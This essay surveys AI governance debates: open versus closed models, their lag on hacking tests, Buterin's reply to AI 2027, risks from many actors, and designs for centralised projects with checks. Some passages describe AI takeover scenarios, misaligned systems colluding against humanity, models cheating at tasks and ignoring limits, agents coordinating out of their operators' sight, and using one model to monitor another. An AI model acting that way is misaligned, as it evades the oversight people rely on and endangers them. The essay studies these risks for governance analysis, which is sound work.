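OpenAI began in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory. In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) described AI as an extension of individual human wills that should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". It encouraged its researchers to publish and promised to share any patents with the world. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reproduced the press release the same day, but in that version the phrase ends "as is possible safely". The version on OpenAI's website today omits "safely", which is odd because that word best justifies what the company did next.

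OpenAI's founders also feared that a single person or company would control AI. In 2017 they wanted to set up a company to raise the billions of dollars they needed for computers. According to OpenAI (2024), Elon Musk, then its co-chair, demanded majority ownership, absolute control and the post of chief executive. ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* quotes an email in which two other founders, Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman, objected that this could give Musk "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces a passage in which they listed avoiding an "AGI dictatorship" among OpenAI's goals and reminded Musk that he feared one under Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. By 2023 Musk was building a competitor, and Fortune (2023) quotes him warning against a "unipolar world" dominated by one company. People who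 fear that someone else will control AI have often responded by starting another AI company.

Sutskever had doubts about openness from early on. In an email that Willison (2024) quotes, he wrote that if AI suddenly improved very fast and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help anyone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He took the "Open" in OpenAI to mean that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and thought it fine to keep the science private.

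OpenAI has largely followed this policy, selling access to its best models and keeping their weights secret, but in August 2025 it published an open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests, this model scores 141 and GPT-5, which OpenAI released two days later, scores 150. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) shows that in 2024 the organisation cut its mission to one sentence about AGI benefiting all of humanity, which does not mention safety.

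Sharing a model's weights protects people more securely than selling them access. A company or government can cut off a customer, as users of Fable 5 discovered in June 2026, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. This reassures people who fear a monopoly but alarms those who fear misuse.

### How far open models trail closed ones

Researchers measure the gap between open and closed models by finding the closed model that a new open model matches and counting the months between their releases. Epoch AI found that, between January and May 2026, open models lagged by an average of four months on its general index.

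The most detailed comparison of open and closed models' hacking skills is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which Britain's AI Security Institute published in July 2026. The institute gave models 70 short tasks and a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched closed models from February on the short tasks. On the long attack, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported a similar lag for GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3.

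| Measured by | Ability | Lag of the best open model |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months on average |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Long simulated attack | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |

The real gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 4–6 months on tests whose questions are public but 8–10 months on private ones, perhaps because developers prepare for tests they can see. None of these figures includes models that companies use internally before release. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

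An open-weight model can trail the best closed models by only a few months and still be much less reliable. Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts in a test by NIST (2026), the American standards agency. The two best closed models completed it in six and seven. However, Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete all of AISI's simulated attacks, had appeared only in April. The simulation had no defenders trying to stop the attack.

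How much protection a short lag provides depends on how fast AI is improving. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin explained in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if everyone's AI capabilities grow exponentially, the ratio between the leader's and a follower's stays the same, but if the growth rate itself rises, the ratio grows.

If a follower is always six months behind and capability doubles every six months, the leader's AI is always twice as capable. If capability is instead proportional to 1/*m*, where *m* is the number of months until some date at which it would become infinite, the leader's AI is 1 + 6/*m* times as capable as the follower's. That is 1.25 times with two years to go, and 4 times with two months to go. No real technology becomes infinitely capable, but the example shows how a follower could stay just six months behind and still become defenceless.

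### Buterin's reply to AI 2027

In the catastrophic ending of *AI 2027*, an AI called Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with engineered germs. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, accepts the scenario's pace for the sake of argument, although he expects slower progress. He objects that the attacker becomes almost godlike while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are now, even though people in the same scenario cure cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies with factories by 2030, the second-strongest should be able to fit buildings with air filters, germ-killing lamps and sensors.

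He roughly estimates that better air quality might cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, devices that tell people within hours that they are infected by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to the immune system by a factor of 1.5. If these effects multiply, transmission falls by a factor of 18. Someone with measles infects about 12 to 18 others in a population without immunity, so each case would lead to at most one more and an outbreak could not grow.

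Buterin offers these figures as rough guesses, and a superintelligent AI could design germs to get around any defences it knew about. But his argument does not require perfect defences. An AI that already held a powerful position would have a lot to lose from an attack that partly failed, so a good chance of failure might deter it.

The defences work only if Consensus-1 does not control all the local police forces and other bodies that protect people, cannot hack everyone's defences at once, and cannot persuade people that they need no defences. To counter persuasion, Buterin proposes AI that runs on a person's own device, is loyal to that person and checks what they see online. This assistant would be less clever than Consensus-1, but people would no longer have to resist persuasion without help.

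Buterin concludes from this that hostility to open-weight models and eagerness to beat China are both riskier than many people think, because defence is unrealistic mainly if one actor gets far ahead. He still wants to slow down superintelligence, preferably through a treaty on the most advanced hardware, and does not think openness justifies speeding up frontier AI development.

Kokotajlo (2025), *AI 2027*'s lead author, replied in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He imagined that by 2028 the leading companies would have absorbed or crushed their rivals, leaving no independent second-strongest AI to install the filters. Nobody in that ending learns how to make AI loyal, so people could not trust a personal AI assistant either. He also thought a defender six months behind would probably lose, and that a company careful enough to build trustworthy AI would fall more than three months behind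 its rivals.

Tom Davidson, one of the Forethought researchers who studied the idea of a single Western project, was more hopeful. He argued that an AI would need years to build the factories and robots for a takeover, so a defender six months behind might still be able to stop it. Davidson saw this as a reason not to merge the developers. Kokotajlo himself agreed with Buterin that people should not treat a single dominant AI as the only way forward.

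Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent advocate of halting AI development, raised a more practical difficulty. If defensive AI naturally keeps up with harmful AI, he asked, where is the AI that talks people out of delusions that chatbots have encouraged? Even when a defence is possible, somebody has to build it, pay for it and install it before the attack.

Buterin's argument is therefore more convincing as a warning against letting one actor pull ahead than as a forecast that people would survive if one did. Kokotajlo challenged him to write his own year-by-year scenario in which the defences arrive in time. That would be a good test, because most of the disagreement is about who would build the defences and when.

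### The danger of many independent actors

Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015) attacked OpenAI's plan to share its research in the month the laboratory opened. The essay imagines a careful Dr Good, who spends years testing an AI, and a Dr Amoral, who only wants to finish first. If they start on equal terms, Dr Amoral wins because working carelessly is faster. Dr Good can win only by attracting better researchers and keeping their discoveries private, but an open laboratory gives those discoveries to Dr Amoral.

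The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call the general form of this problem the unilateralist's curse. When any member of a group can take a step alone, the decision falls to whoever most underestimates the danger, even if nobody in the group is malicious. If nine laboratories think a model is too dangerous to publish, but a tenth has the same model and disagrees, the model will still be published.

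The effect of numbers is easy to calculate. Suppose there are *n* independent actors, and each has a probability *p* of being reckless enough to attempt something disastrous. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 2%, the chance that somebody is reckless is 2% with one actor and 18.3% with ten. But ten actors can defend themselves against one another. Let *q* be the chance that their defences fail once somebody has been reckless, and suppose that a lone actor would face no defence. Ten actors are then safer than one only if 18.3% × *q* is less than 2%, so *q* must be below about 11%.

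| Number of actors | Chance that at least one is reckless | Defences must fail less often than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | – |
| 3 | 5.9% | 34% |
| 10 | 18.3% | 11% |
| 100 | 86.7% | 2.3% |

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* or *q*, but the defence required rises quickly with the number of groups that can cause a disaster. If three companies can each cause one, defence has to work about two times in three, and if a hundred groups can, it has to work almost every time. An open-weight model with dangerous abilities puts the world closer to the last row, or beyond it.

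The threshold also changes if *p* does. If racing doubled *p* to 4% for each of the ten actors, they would be safer than a lone actor only if *q* were below 6%. If instead the lone actor were twice as reckless because nobody could punish it, as Cotton-Barratt's account of power suggests, defences could fail up to 22% of the time and ten actors would still be safer.

The result changes again if the actors tend to fail together. In an extreme case, either all ten are reckless or none is. The chance that they are reckless is only 2%, but if they are, no careful actor is left to defend anyone, so ten actors are exactly as dangerous as one.

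A mixed case is more realistic. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a shared fault makes every actor reckless, and otherwise each actor has a separate 1% chance of being reckless. The threshold for *q* barely changes, but good defences now reduce the risk less. If defences fail 5% of the time, ten independent actors face a 0.9% risk of disaster, whereas ten actors exposed to a possible shared fault face about 1.5%. Even perfect defences could not bring the second group's risk below 1%.

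Counting actors also treats them all as equally strong. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argued in *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (Windows on Theory, July 2026) that well-meaning actors could win in many areas if they held most of the computing power and used it wisely. A hundred reckless groups with a few chips each might be easier to stop than one with a data centre. This is plausible where attacker and defender both rely mainly on thinking, but less so where a small group needs to succeed only once.

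### Why software may favour defenders

Barak expects AI to help defenders of software more than attackers in the end. Companies leave flaws in their products because programmers' time is expensive and customers pay for new features. Hospitals and town halls leave known flaws open because they cannot afford staff to install every update and watch the network at night. AI could make it cheap to fix flaws, install updates and monitor networks. As an example of what patience can achieve, Barak cites TeX, a typesetting program that is nearly free of bugs. Its author, Donald Knuth, stopped adding features in 1990 and has only corrected errors since.

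Buterin reaches the same conclusion by arguing that developers can act before attackers. A developer with an excellent bug-finding AI can run it before releasing a program, leaving few bugs for an attacker with the same AI to find. The argument fails if only the attacker has the AI, so it supports wide access.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, which OpenAI (2026) traced to an internal test of its own models, shows how access to AI models can help defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff tried to use leading commercial models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The requests contained real attack code, and the models' safeguards, which could not tell a defender from an attacker, blocked them. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2 on their own computers and did in hours what would usually take days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen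 passwords in the records from leaving the company. Willison thinks the incident is the strongest case yet that unequal access to models makes software harder to secure.

The Hugging Face incident is good evidence for giving defenders capable models, but weaker evidence for releasing those models to everyone. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to a programme that places fewer restrictions on vetted defenders, and that access might have been enough if Hugging Face had already had it. Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, says the incident is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models. But defenders who need permission depend on whoever grants it, and a little-known organisation may not get it in time.

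The same family of models can also help attackers. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes in its source code but had not yet sent them to users. Each fix showed where the flaw was, and the model worked out how to exploit it. The model succeeded against six Firefox releases.

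Henry Papadatos, who runs the AI safety non-profit SaferAI, thinks that advocates of openness overstate its benefits to defenders. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, he points out that a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital cannot. In Project Glasswing, volunteers could not keep up with the flaws that AI was finding in their code, which supports his view. Defenders may well have the advantage in software in the long run, but over the next few years much depends on how fast they can install fixes.

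### Why biology is harder to defend

Biological attackers face obstacles that hackers do not. They need materials, equipment and practical skill, and must avoid detection while they use them. Barak notes that attacks with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons are very rare, whereas cyberattacks happen all the time. But he thinks a lack of information is more likely to hold back biological attackers than chemical or nuclear ones. An AI that supplied the information would therefore remove more of the difficulty of a biological attack.

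Defence is also slower in biology than in software. A browser company can send a repair to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine has to be tested and manufactured, and then people have to agree to take it. Deaths are permanent, whereas a company can restore its files from a backup. Barak is much less sure whether AI favours attack or defence in biology than he is about software.

There is little evidence on the contribution of open models. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that the safeguards of GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than those of the American models it used for comparison. This shows what the model will answer, but little about whether the answers would enable anyone to make a weapon. The safeguards also matter less than they would in a commercial model because, according to AISI, people who have the weights can often remove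 a model's training to refuse.

Many of the best defences against biological threats do not require ordinary people to have strong AI. Air filters protect everyone in a building. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer is trying to assemble a dangerous virus, and laboratories can monitor sewage for new ones. Spreading these protections widely would be a form of distributed defence that a government could provide without publishing any models. The case for wide access to AI is therefore weaker in biology than in software, although researchers who develop the defences still need good models.

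### Restricting access or building resilience

Barak's larger worry is that measures against one danger can increase another. Restricting models to governments and trusted companies might prevent misuse, but could also put a small, unelected group in charge. He particularly worries about policies that reduce competition between AI companies or limit the best AI to "the blessed few". He accepts some restrictions, but wants them to be narrow and to address risks that someone has measured.

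One of his stories shows how a country could end up with a closed project without planning one. AI takes many people's jobs and the public turns against it. Terrorists then use it in a serious but not catastrophic attack. The government panics and stops the general release of new models, partly because it wants the computing power for itself. From then on, only the laboratories and the national security agencies use frontier AI. China stops publishing its models and starts a secret programme of its own. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary lead and is tempted to strike first.

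By the end of this story, outside scrutiny and distributed defence are gone, and the remaining competition is mainly between two states. The events of June 2026 make its first steps seem less far-fetched, though the American government lifted its controls within weeks. The story is only an illustration, and Barak considers this kind of disaster inherently unpredictable.

Barak argues that if a model is trustworthy enough for military work and training new AI, which he considers the riskiest uses, its developer should be able to make it safe enough to sell. This is his answer to people who would limit such powerful models to governments and developers because they think safeguards are too unreliable for public use. He adds that mistakes in a closed environment are more likely to go unnoticed. His argument is strong if the worry is that a model might deceive its developers, but weaker if the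 worry is that it obeys every user, because a soldier and a terrorist would ask it for different things.

Barak would rely partly on AI that monitors customers' use of AI. A North Korean spy who risks only a refusal may as well try, he suggests, but one who fears exposure may not. This works for models that a company runs on its own computers. It does nothing about a copy that the spy has downloaded, so it supports wide commercial access more than open weights. (It also suits Barak's employer, which sells such access, though he says that he speaks only for himself.)

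The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a broader case for resilience in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that limiting powerful AI to a few developers would be hard to enforce and would make society fragile, because many services would come to depend on the same few models. They would put more effort into limiting the damage from attacks, whatever tools the attackers use. Email filters, for instance, catch fraudulent messages whether a person or an AI wrote them. Such measures are useful even if predictions about AI are wrong. The weakness of this approach is that society has to survive the first attack to learn from it, which is reasonable to expect with fraud but risky to assume with a pandemic.

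It is also doubtful that restriction can work for long. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, points out that many rules are based on the assumption that dangerous AI requires huge data centres, which regulators can find and count. Smaller models, better algorithms and training spread over many sites could all undermine this assumption. Kembery cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a fixed level falls about a thousandfold in five years, halving roughly every six months. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics card lag the best AI by a year or less.

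If these trends continue, any particular dangerous ability will eventually become cheap to obtain, and keeping today's models closed mostly delays access to it. Barak accepts this about refusals to answer questions on weapons, and wants to use the delay to build better defences. Delay can be valuable, because publishing a model is irreversible and a developer who waits six months can still publish it later.

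The spread of AI is less certain than falling costs suggest. Open-weight models near the frontier exist because a few companies, most of them Chinese, spend large sums training them and then give them away. These companies could stop for commercial reasons, or their government could stop them, as it does in Barak's story. Everyone would keep the models they already had, but those would soon be out of date. A country that relied on open models for its defence would therefore depend on a few foreign companies continuing to release new ones.

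### When many AI systems fail together

AI models from different companies may not provide independent defences. In 2023 Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, worried that AI would encourage "monocultures" in which investors who consult the same source all make the same decision. A similar problem could affect AI agents that guard networks or manage power grids. An attacker who found a way to trick one widely used model could try the same trick on every organisation that relied on that model.

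Barak sees an advantage in many organisations running their security through the same AI, because its developer can fix a weakness once for all of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about dependence on a few models applies to this arrangement. Sharing a system reduces risk if its developer usually finds weaknesses before attackers do, and otherwise increases it.

In the discussion of Buterin's essay, the AI researcher Abram Demski argued that even thousands of leading AI companies might not provide real variety, because they would use similar methods and data. Text that one AI writes can also end up in another's training data and make it behave similarly. Open models might then share the faults of the closed models they are supposed to protect people from.

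AI systems with different faults could still cooperate against people. Lukas Finnveden, who worked with Davidson on AI-enabled coups, thought that several misaligned superintelligences might overthrow humanity together and divide the gains. Davidson replied that any one of them could gain by betraying the others to humans, who can promise a reward and have courts to enforce that promise. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, or could tell which AI was telling the truth. Another participant, Thane Ruthenis, thought that people could not hold a superintelligence to any bargain once it no longer needed them.

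Barak thinks current models are unlikely to collude with each other. In his view, they misunderstand instructions, cheat at tasks or ignore obvious limits, but they do not secretly pursue long-term aims of their own. A company can therefore use one model to monitor another, since the two have different instructions and no shared goal. He accepts that this could change as models become more capable.

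In May 2026, OpenAI's agents used a German website to leave messages for one another. This is a reason for some caution, because it shows that agents can coordinate in ways their operators did not intend, even without long-term aims. But those agents all belonged to one company, so the incident is weak evidence about whether a rival company's models would have joined them or reported them.

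## Designs that centralise development but keep checks

Because nobody can recall a model after publishing its weights, some writers would rather let only a few groups develop models and limit what those groups can do. Most of the checks these writers propose would help people stop a dangerous model, but would do much less to help people get access to a model that the project's leaders had kept for themselves.

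Hastings-Woodhouse would add seven safety features to a project under the US government's direct control. A shorter proposal, from an online discussion of centralisation, would have the central body do only pre-training, the most expensive stage, and leave the later stages to competing firms. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a project that a coalition of democracies would own and govern. Bostrom's *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025) would leave development to companies and let investors worldwide buy shares in them.

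| | US project with a safety board | Pre-training project | International project | Open Global Investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | US government, perhaps through contractors | Not specified | Member countries and investors, with 52% for the US | Shareholders in many countries |
| Who votes | A board of experts, on technical safety only | Not specified | Member countries, in proportion to their shares | Shareholders, some with far more votes than others |
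| Who gets the models | Whoever the government chooses | Competing firms, which sell adapted versions | Members, and other countries on limited terms | Whoever the company chooses to sell to |
| Who inspects | The board and a special inspector general | Unspecified monitors | Founding members | Regulators and, to some extent, investors |
| If leaders break the rules | Staff or the board halt the work | Not specified | Founding members withhold keys or shut down data centres | Courts, regulators and shareholders step in |

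### A safety board with binding powers

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a civilian Board of technical experts with the legal power to stop the project's work. The technical teams would go before the Board after planning a large training run, after pre-training, before anyone in the project used the model, and before the model got access to more systems or data. Each time, they would present a safety case to show that the model was safe, and they could not continue until a supermajority of the Board accepted it. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks pauses are likely because developers may be able to train very advanced AI before anyone can write a watertight safety case for it.

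The existing body most like the AGI Board is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees American nuclear weapons sites. The president nominates up to five members, the Senate confirms them, and no party may hold more than three seats. If the AGI Board copied these numbers and required four votes out of five, the president's party could not approve a model on its own. The Department of Energy can reject the nuclear board's recommendations, whereas the AGI project would have to obey its Board.

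The Board would depend on what the staff told it. Staff would report every quarter, whenever the computing power used for training rose by a set multiple, and whenever a model showed any of a list of worrying abilities. For emergencies, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a channel like CRITIC, which carries urgent intelligence to the American president. In its first year, CRITIC cut delivery time from nine and a half hours to less than one.

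An employee who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a panel outside the normal chain of command, and could stay anonymous by sending a representative. Any technical employee could halt a training run at once, as any worker at a Toyota plant can stop the production line, but longer pauses would need approval from higher up. The person who carried out the halt would have had no contact with the model, in case it had learned to manipulate people.

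A special inspector general with AI expertise would audit the project, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Another body, independent of the builders, would track China's progress so that the builders could not exaggerate it to justify hurrying.

These measures mostly guard against accidents. Domestic competition is gone, and nothing in the plan gives outsiders AI good enough to defend themselves. The Board and the inspector general replace some of the lost scrutiny, though the project may already employ many of the people qualified to serve on them. The need for human cooperation lasts longer than in an ordinary closed project, because staff can stop the work and Hastings-Woodhouse would cap how far AI may speed up research. (If research ran 30 times faster, people might have to spend 30 times as many hours reviewing it.)

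Hastings-Woodhouse limits the Board to technical safety, partly to keep the Board itself from becoming too powerful. The Board would not decide how the government used its AI, though Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that the line between safety and strategy is blurred. The danger of concentrated power is outside the plan's scope.

### Separating pre-training from sales

The pre-training project would only train each new model, assess whether it could cause a catastrophe, and do any further training the assessment required. More than five private companies would adapt the models, build products from them and compete for customers. Some countries organise electricity in a similar way, with one owner of the grid and many retailers.

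This design keeps competition where it helps customers and removes it where it might make developers careless. No domestic rival could start a larger pre-training run, so the project would not have to race anyone at home. It could not charge the public monopoly prices or use its profits to influence politics. In its study of a single Western project, Forethought likewise suggests restricting such a project's right to make money, lobby politicians, buy advertising or invest in the media.

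Outside scrutiny would be better than in a fully closed project, because the companies would work closely with the models and want to know about the models' faults. Their products would also give other people some means of defence. But all the companies would depend on one supplier, and a fault from pre-training could reach every product.

The hardest limit to enforce is on what the project does with its own models. To find out how dangerous a model is, the project has to turn it into an agent that can do AI research. The project would therefore have the best AI researcher in the country before anyone else did, and could use it to develop the next model. A law could forbid this, but an inspector would struggle to tell a long test from actual use. The companies might also start a new race if later stages of training turned out to add most of a model's ability. The person who proposed the idea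 says more work is needed to show whether anyone could reliably limit the project's power.

### Intelsat and the international project

Forethought's international project follows the example of Intelsat, which set up a global network of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) explains that the United States could have built the network alone but wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War. In August 1964, two years after Congress passed a law committing the country to a global system, the United States signed interim agreements with European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia.

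The United States had 60.1% of the votes, but for important decisions it also needed partners with another 12.5%. On some matters, including budgets and launches, it needed only 8.5% from partners after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them.

In return for this early control, the United States promised to renegotiate. The permanent agreements took effect in 1973 and capped its vote at 40%. This is a precedent for a dominant country giving up its majority as promised. However, American negotiators had expected their technological lead to shrink, and the satellites gave them no way to overpower their partners. Forethought accepts that a country whose lead in AI was growing might be less willing to make the same deal.

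The AGI project would have nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, and the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, which are essential to making chips. Other countries, including China, could join later. Members would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to build the AI.

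The United States would own 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to all countries in good standing, and the project would sell the remaining 23% to other members and to companies. Countries would vote in proportion to their shares, and companies would have no vote. The United States could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model and which principles it must follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of the nine).

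The founders' agreement is the more important of these two requirements. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares would carry votes, and the United States would hold 52/77 of those, or about 68%, which is enough to reach two thirds by itself. The draft treaty in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* requires two thirds of the votes for major decisions but leaves out the founders' agreement. Anyone who adopted the draft would need to restore that requirement.

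Forethought argues for fixing each country's share because, after AGI, a country might be able to increase its population very quickly, with digital citizens or with artificial wombs and robots to raise the children. If every citizen had a vote, the fastest-growing country could take over. Giving every country an equal vote would create a different problem, since each person in about 100 small countries would have at least 100 times as much voting power as an American. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies because each would fear the others and insist on checks, and the rest could resist if one turned authoritarian.

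The arrangement would be temporary. Members would have to agree on a permanent one within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. By then they should know more about the problem and have AI to help them. But if progress is as fast as Forethought fears, five years would give the leading member plenty of time to become too strong to negotiate with.

Countries outside the project would be in good standing if they did not attack members or train very large models without permission. They would receive some of the profits, limited access to the models and a promise that nobody would use the AI to violate their sovereignty. Members would refuse AI-related trade with countries that broke the rules. These terms give outsiders a reason not to race or steal models, but protect them poorly against the project itself, which would decide who was in good standing and which models to share.

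The members would largely stop competing with each other. Eight governments besides the American one would scrutinise the project, more scrutiny than a national project would face, and they would hold some physical means of defence. Most of the world would have no such oversight or means of defence. The need for human cooperation would fade as AI took over the research, as in any other project.

### Shares that anyone can buy

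Bostrom describes Open Global Investment as "basically the status quo" and wants to move closer to an ideal version of it. Companies would continue to develop AI under government regulation. They would sell shares to people and governments everywhere, including rival powers, perhaps with a 20% limit for any one country. The host government would promise not to nationalise them. Powerful people in many countries would then lose money if anyone seized a company, and a rival government could buy a stake instead of sabotaging the work.

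Bostrom does not say whether there should be one company or several. If there were one, the government might help it buy up its competitors or deny them advanced chips. That would be a centralised project with private owners and paying customers. If there were several, competition would continue much as it does today.

Bostrom also argues that wide shareholding is fairer than nationalisation. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone owns the same amount and 1 when one person owns everything. If Americans, who are 4.2% of the world's population, owned equal parts of a national project and nobody else owned any, the coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates a coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92 for ownership of the world's shares, which is slightly more equal.

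But equal ownership does not guarantee equal control, and a company with millions of shareholders could still answer to very few of them. Three fund managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, cast about a quarter of the votes at large American companies. Bostrom also allows for several classes of shares. In his example, class A shares carry one vote each, class B ten, and class C, which might go to founders, a thousand. If one share in every thousand were class C and the others class A, the class C holders would have 1,000 votes for every 999 that everyone else had.

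Bostrom expects the company and the government to restrain each other. He says in the online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that both would have to favour a plan for it to go ahead, whereas a state project needs only the government's approval. Regulators and investors would provide outside scrutiny. Distributed defence would depend on what the companies chose to sell, and nothing in the governance model would slow the replacement of human staff.

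Forethought has less confidence in company boards. It fears that after AGI a chief executive might outwit the directors and largest shareholders, conspire with them, or ignore them. All of this would be easier if the company's AI took orders from the chief executive.

### An order to withhold the newest model

Suppose each project trains a model far better than any before it, and the project's head orders the staff to reserve it for the leadership's use. The head says the model is too good at hacking to share, which may be true.

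In the US project, the technical staff and the inspector general would know about the order, and so would the Board, because nobody could use the model internally without its approval. The public might never find out, since published audits can leave out anything that threatens national security. Staff could object through the dissent channel. If they persuaded the Board that the model was unsafe, the Board could stop everyone, including the head, from using it. If the model was safe, the Board would have no authority over who got it. Staff would then have to appeal to Congress or to the White House, which might have asked for the order.

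If the pre-training project withheld a new model, the companies that depended on the project would notice quickly, because they would be waiting for a model to sell. They could afford lawyers and would have a strong financial reason to complain. But they could not train a replacement, so they would need a court or regulator to make the project obey the law. The project could reply that it had not finished its safety assessment, and outsiders would find this hard to disprove without access to the model.

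Forethought proposes encrypting the weights of the international project's model and splitting the key among the project's nine founders, using a method such as Shamir's secret sharing. This method hides the key in a curve and gives each founder one point on it. If the curve has degree five, any six points are enough to reconstruct the key, while five reveal nothing about it. The founders would probably learn of an order to use the model when someone asked them to unlock it. If four of them refused, nobody, including the project's head, could use the model.

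The other members could not force the model's release, though, because deployment needs two thirds of the votes and they could never have more than 48% without American support. The likely result is a stalemate in which nobody has the model. That would prevent anyone from using it to take over, but would not help a hospital that needed it to defend its network. The lock also works only until the founders open it. Once the weights are in use on American computers, somebody there might copy them, and the other founders would have to rely on switches that shut down the data centres.

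Under Open Global Investment, the order might be legal, since a company can decide what to sell and to whom. The directors would presumably know about it. Shareholders might learn of it from a whistleblower or the company's public reports, and could replace the directors unless the founders held most of the votes. The US government could use the Defense Production Act to demand the model, but access would then be limited to two parties instead of one.

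Bostrom suggests that foreign governments might also have some control, through data centres that run only while enough countries keep sending coded approval. If there were nine countries and the data centres needed approval from at least four, any six could stop the machines by withholding it, but five could not. This too would deny the company the model without giving it to anyone else.

A competitor could be a better check on a company that withholds its model. Another company with a similar model could profit by selling it, and customers could get it without a vote, a key or a lawsuit. This works only if the competitor is close behind. It would also make a similar model available when the first company had a good reason to withhold its own, which is why Bostrom thinks people who want the leading developer to have more influence over how AI is used might prefer a single company.

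### Could the leaders revoke the checks?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson raise the main objection to all these safeguards in Forethought's study of a single Western project. They argue that leaders can go back on a policy more easily than a company can ignore its competitors, and they ask what would stop a very powerful project from disregarding its checks.

Hastings-Woodhouse's answer is partly legal, because a president alone could not repeal an act of Congress. The project would also prepare for insiders trying to seize power, and stopping them might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. These preparations could work against a rogue director, but they are much less reassuring if the president is involved or if the armed forces already depend on the project's AI.

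The pre-training proposal is meant to keep the project from becoming powerful. That is sensible for money and political influence, but the project's main source of power would be the AI it is allowed to build and test.

Forethought relies more on physical control, because a leader can ignore a vote more easily than a missing key. Half of the project's computing power would be outside the United States. Forethought concedes that the US government might not accept switches that let foreigners shut down its data centres. It mentions a milder version, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only its own.

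The founders also have some bargaining power that does not depend on the treaty. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that the chip industry currently cannot replace, and the Dutch government could threaten to cut off the supply. This threat would be most useful early on because, as Forethought notes, the United States might stop needing such suppliers once it had enough chips or could make its own.

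Bostrom replies that property law is older and better tested than any institution designed for AGI, and that rich and powerful shareholders would defend it. One commenter on *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* objected that foreign governments could no longer trust any American promise under President Trump. Bostrom pointed out that foreigners still buy American assets and that the interest rate on long-term US government debt was not especially high by historical standards. The commenter answered that he owned American assets himself but had no faith in the country.

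The export controls of June 2026 suggest a different weakness, because the US government decided what Anthropic could sell without touching anyone's shares.

Competition also depends on policy. A government can merge companies, as the President does in *AI 2027*, and Bostrom's version with a single company might need the government to do so. But ending competition takes more than the single decision needed to dismiss a board. It means closing or buying several businesses, whose owners, employees and customers would all notice and could resist. Hadshar and Davidson are therefore right that competition is harder to revoke, though this advantage shrinks if one company gets so far ahead that its rivals no longer constrain it.

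William MacAskill, who wrote the plan for an international project, says in a note to Forethought's version with the draft treaty that he has grown more hesitant about the plan. He now thinks it more likely that AI research will speed up only modestly when AI improves its own software, and that companies will solve alignment for ordinary commercial reasons. Either would weaken the case for centralising, because it would be less important for a single project to have time to slow down.
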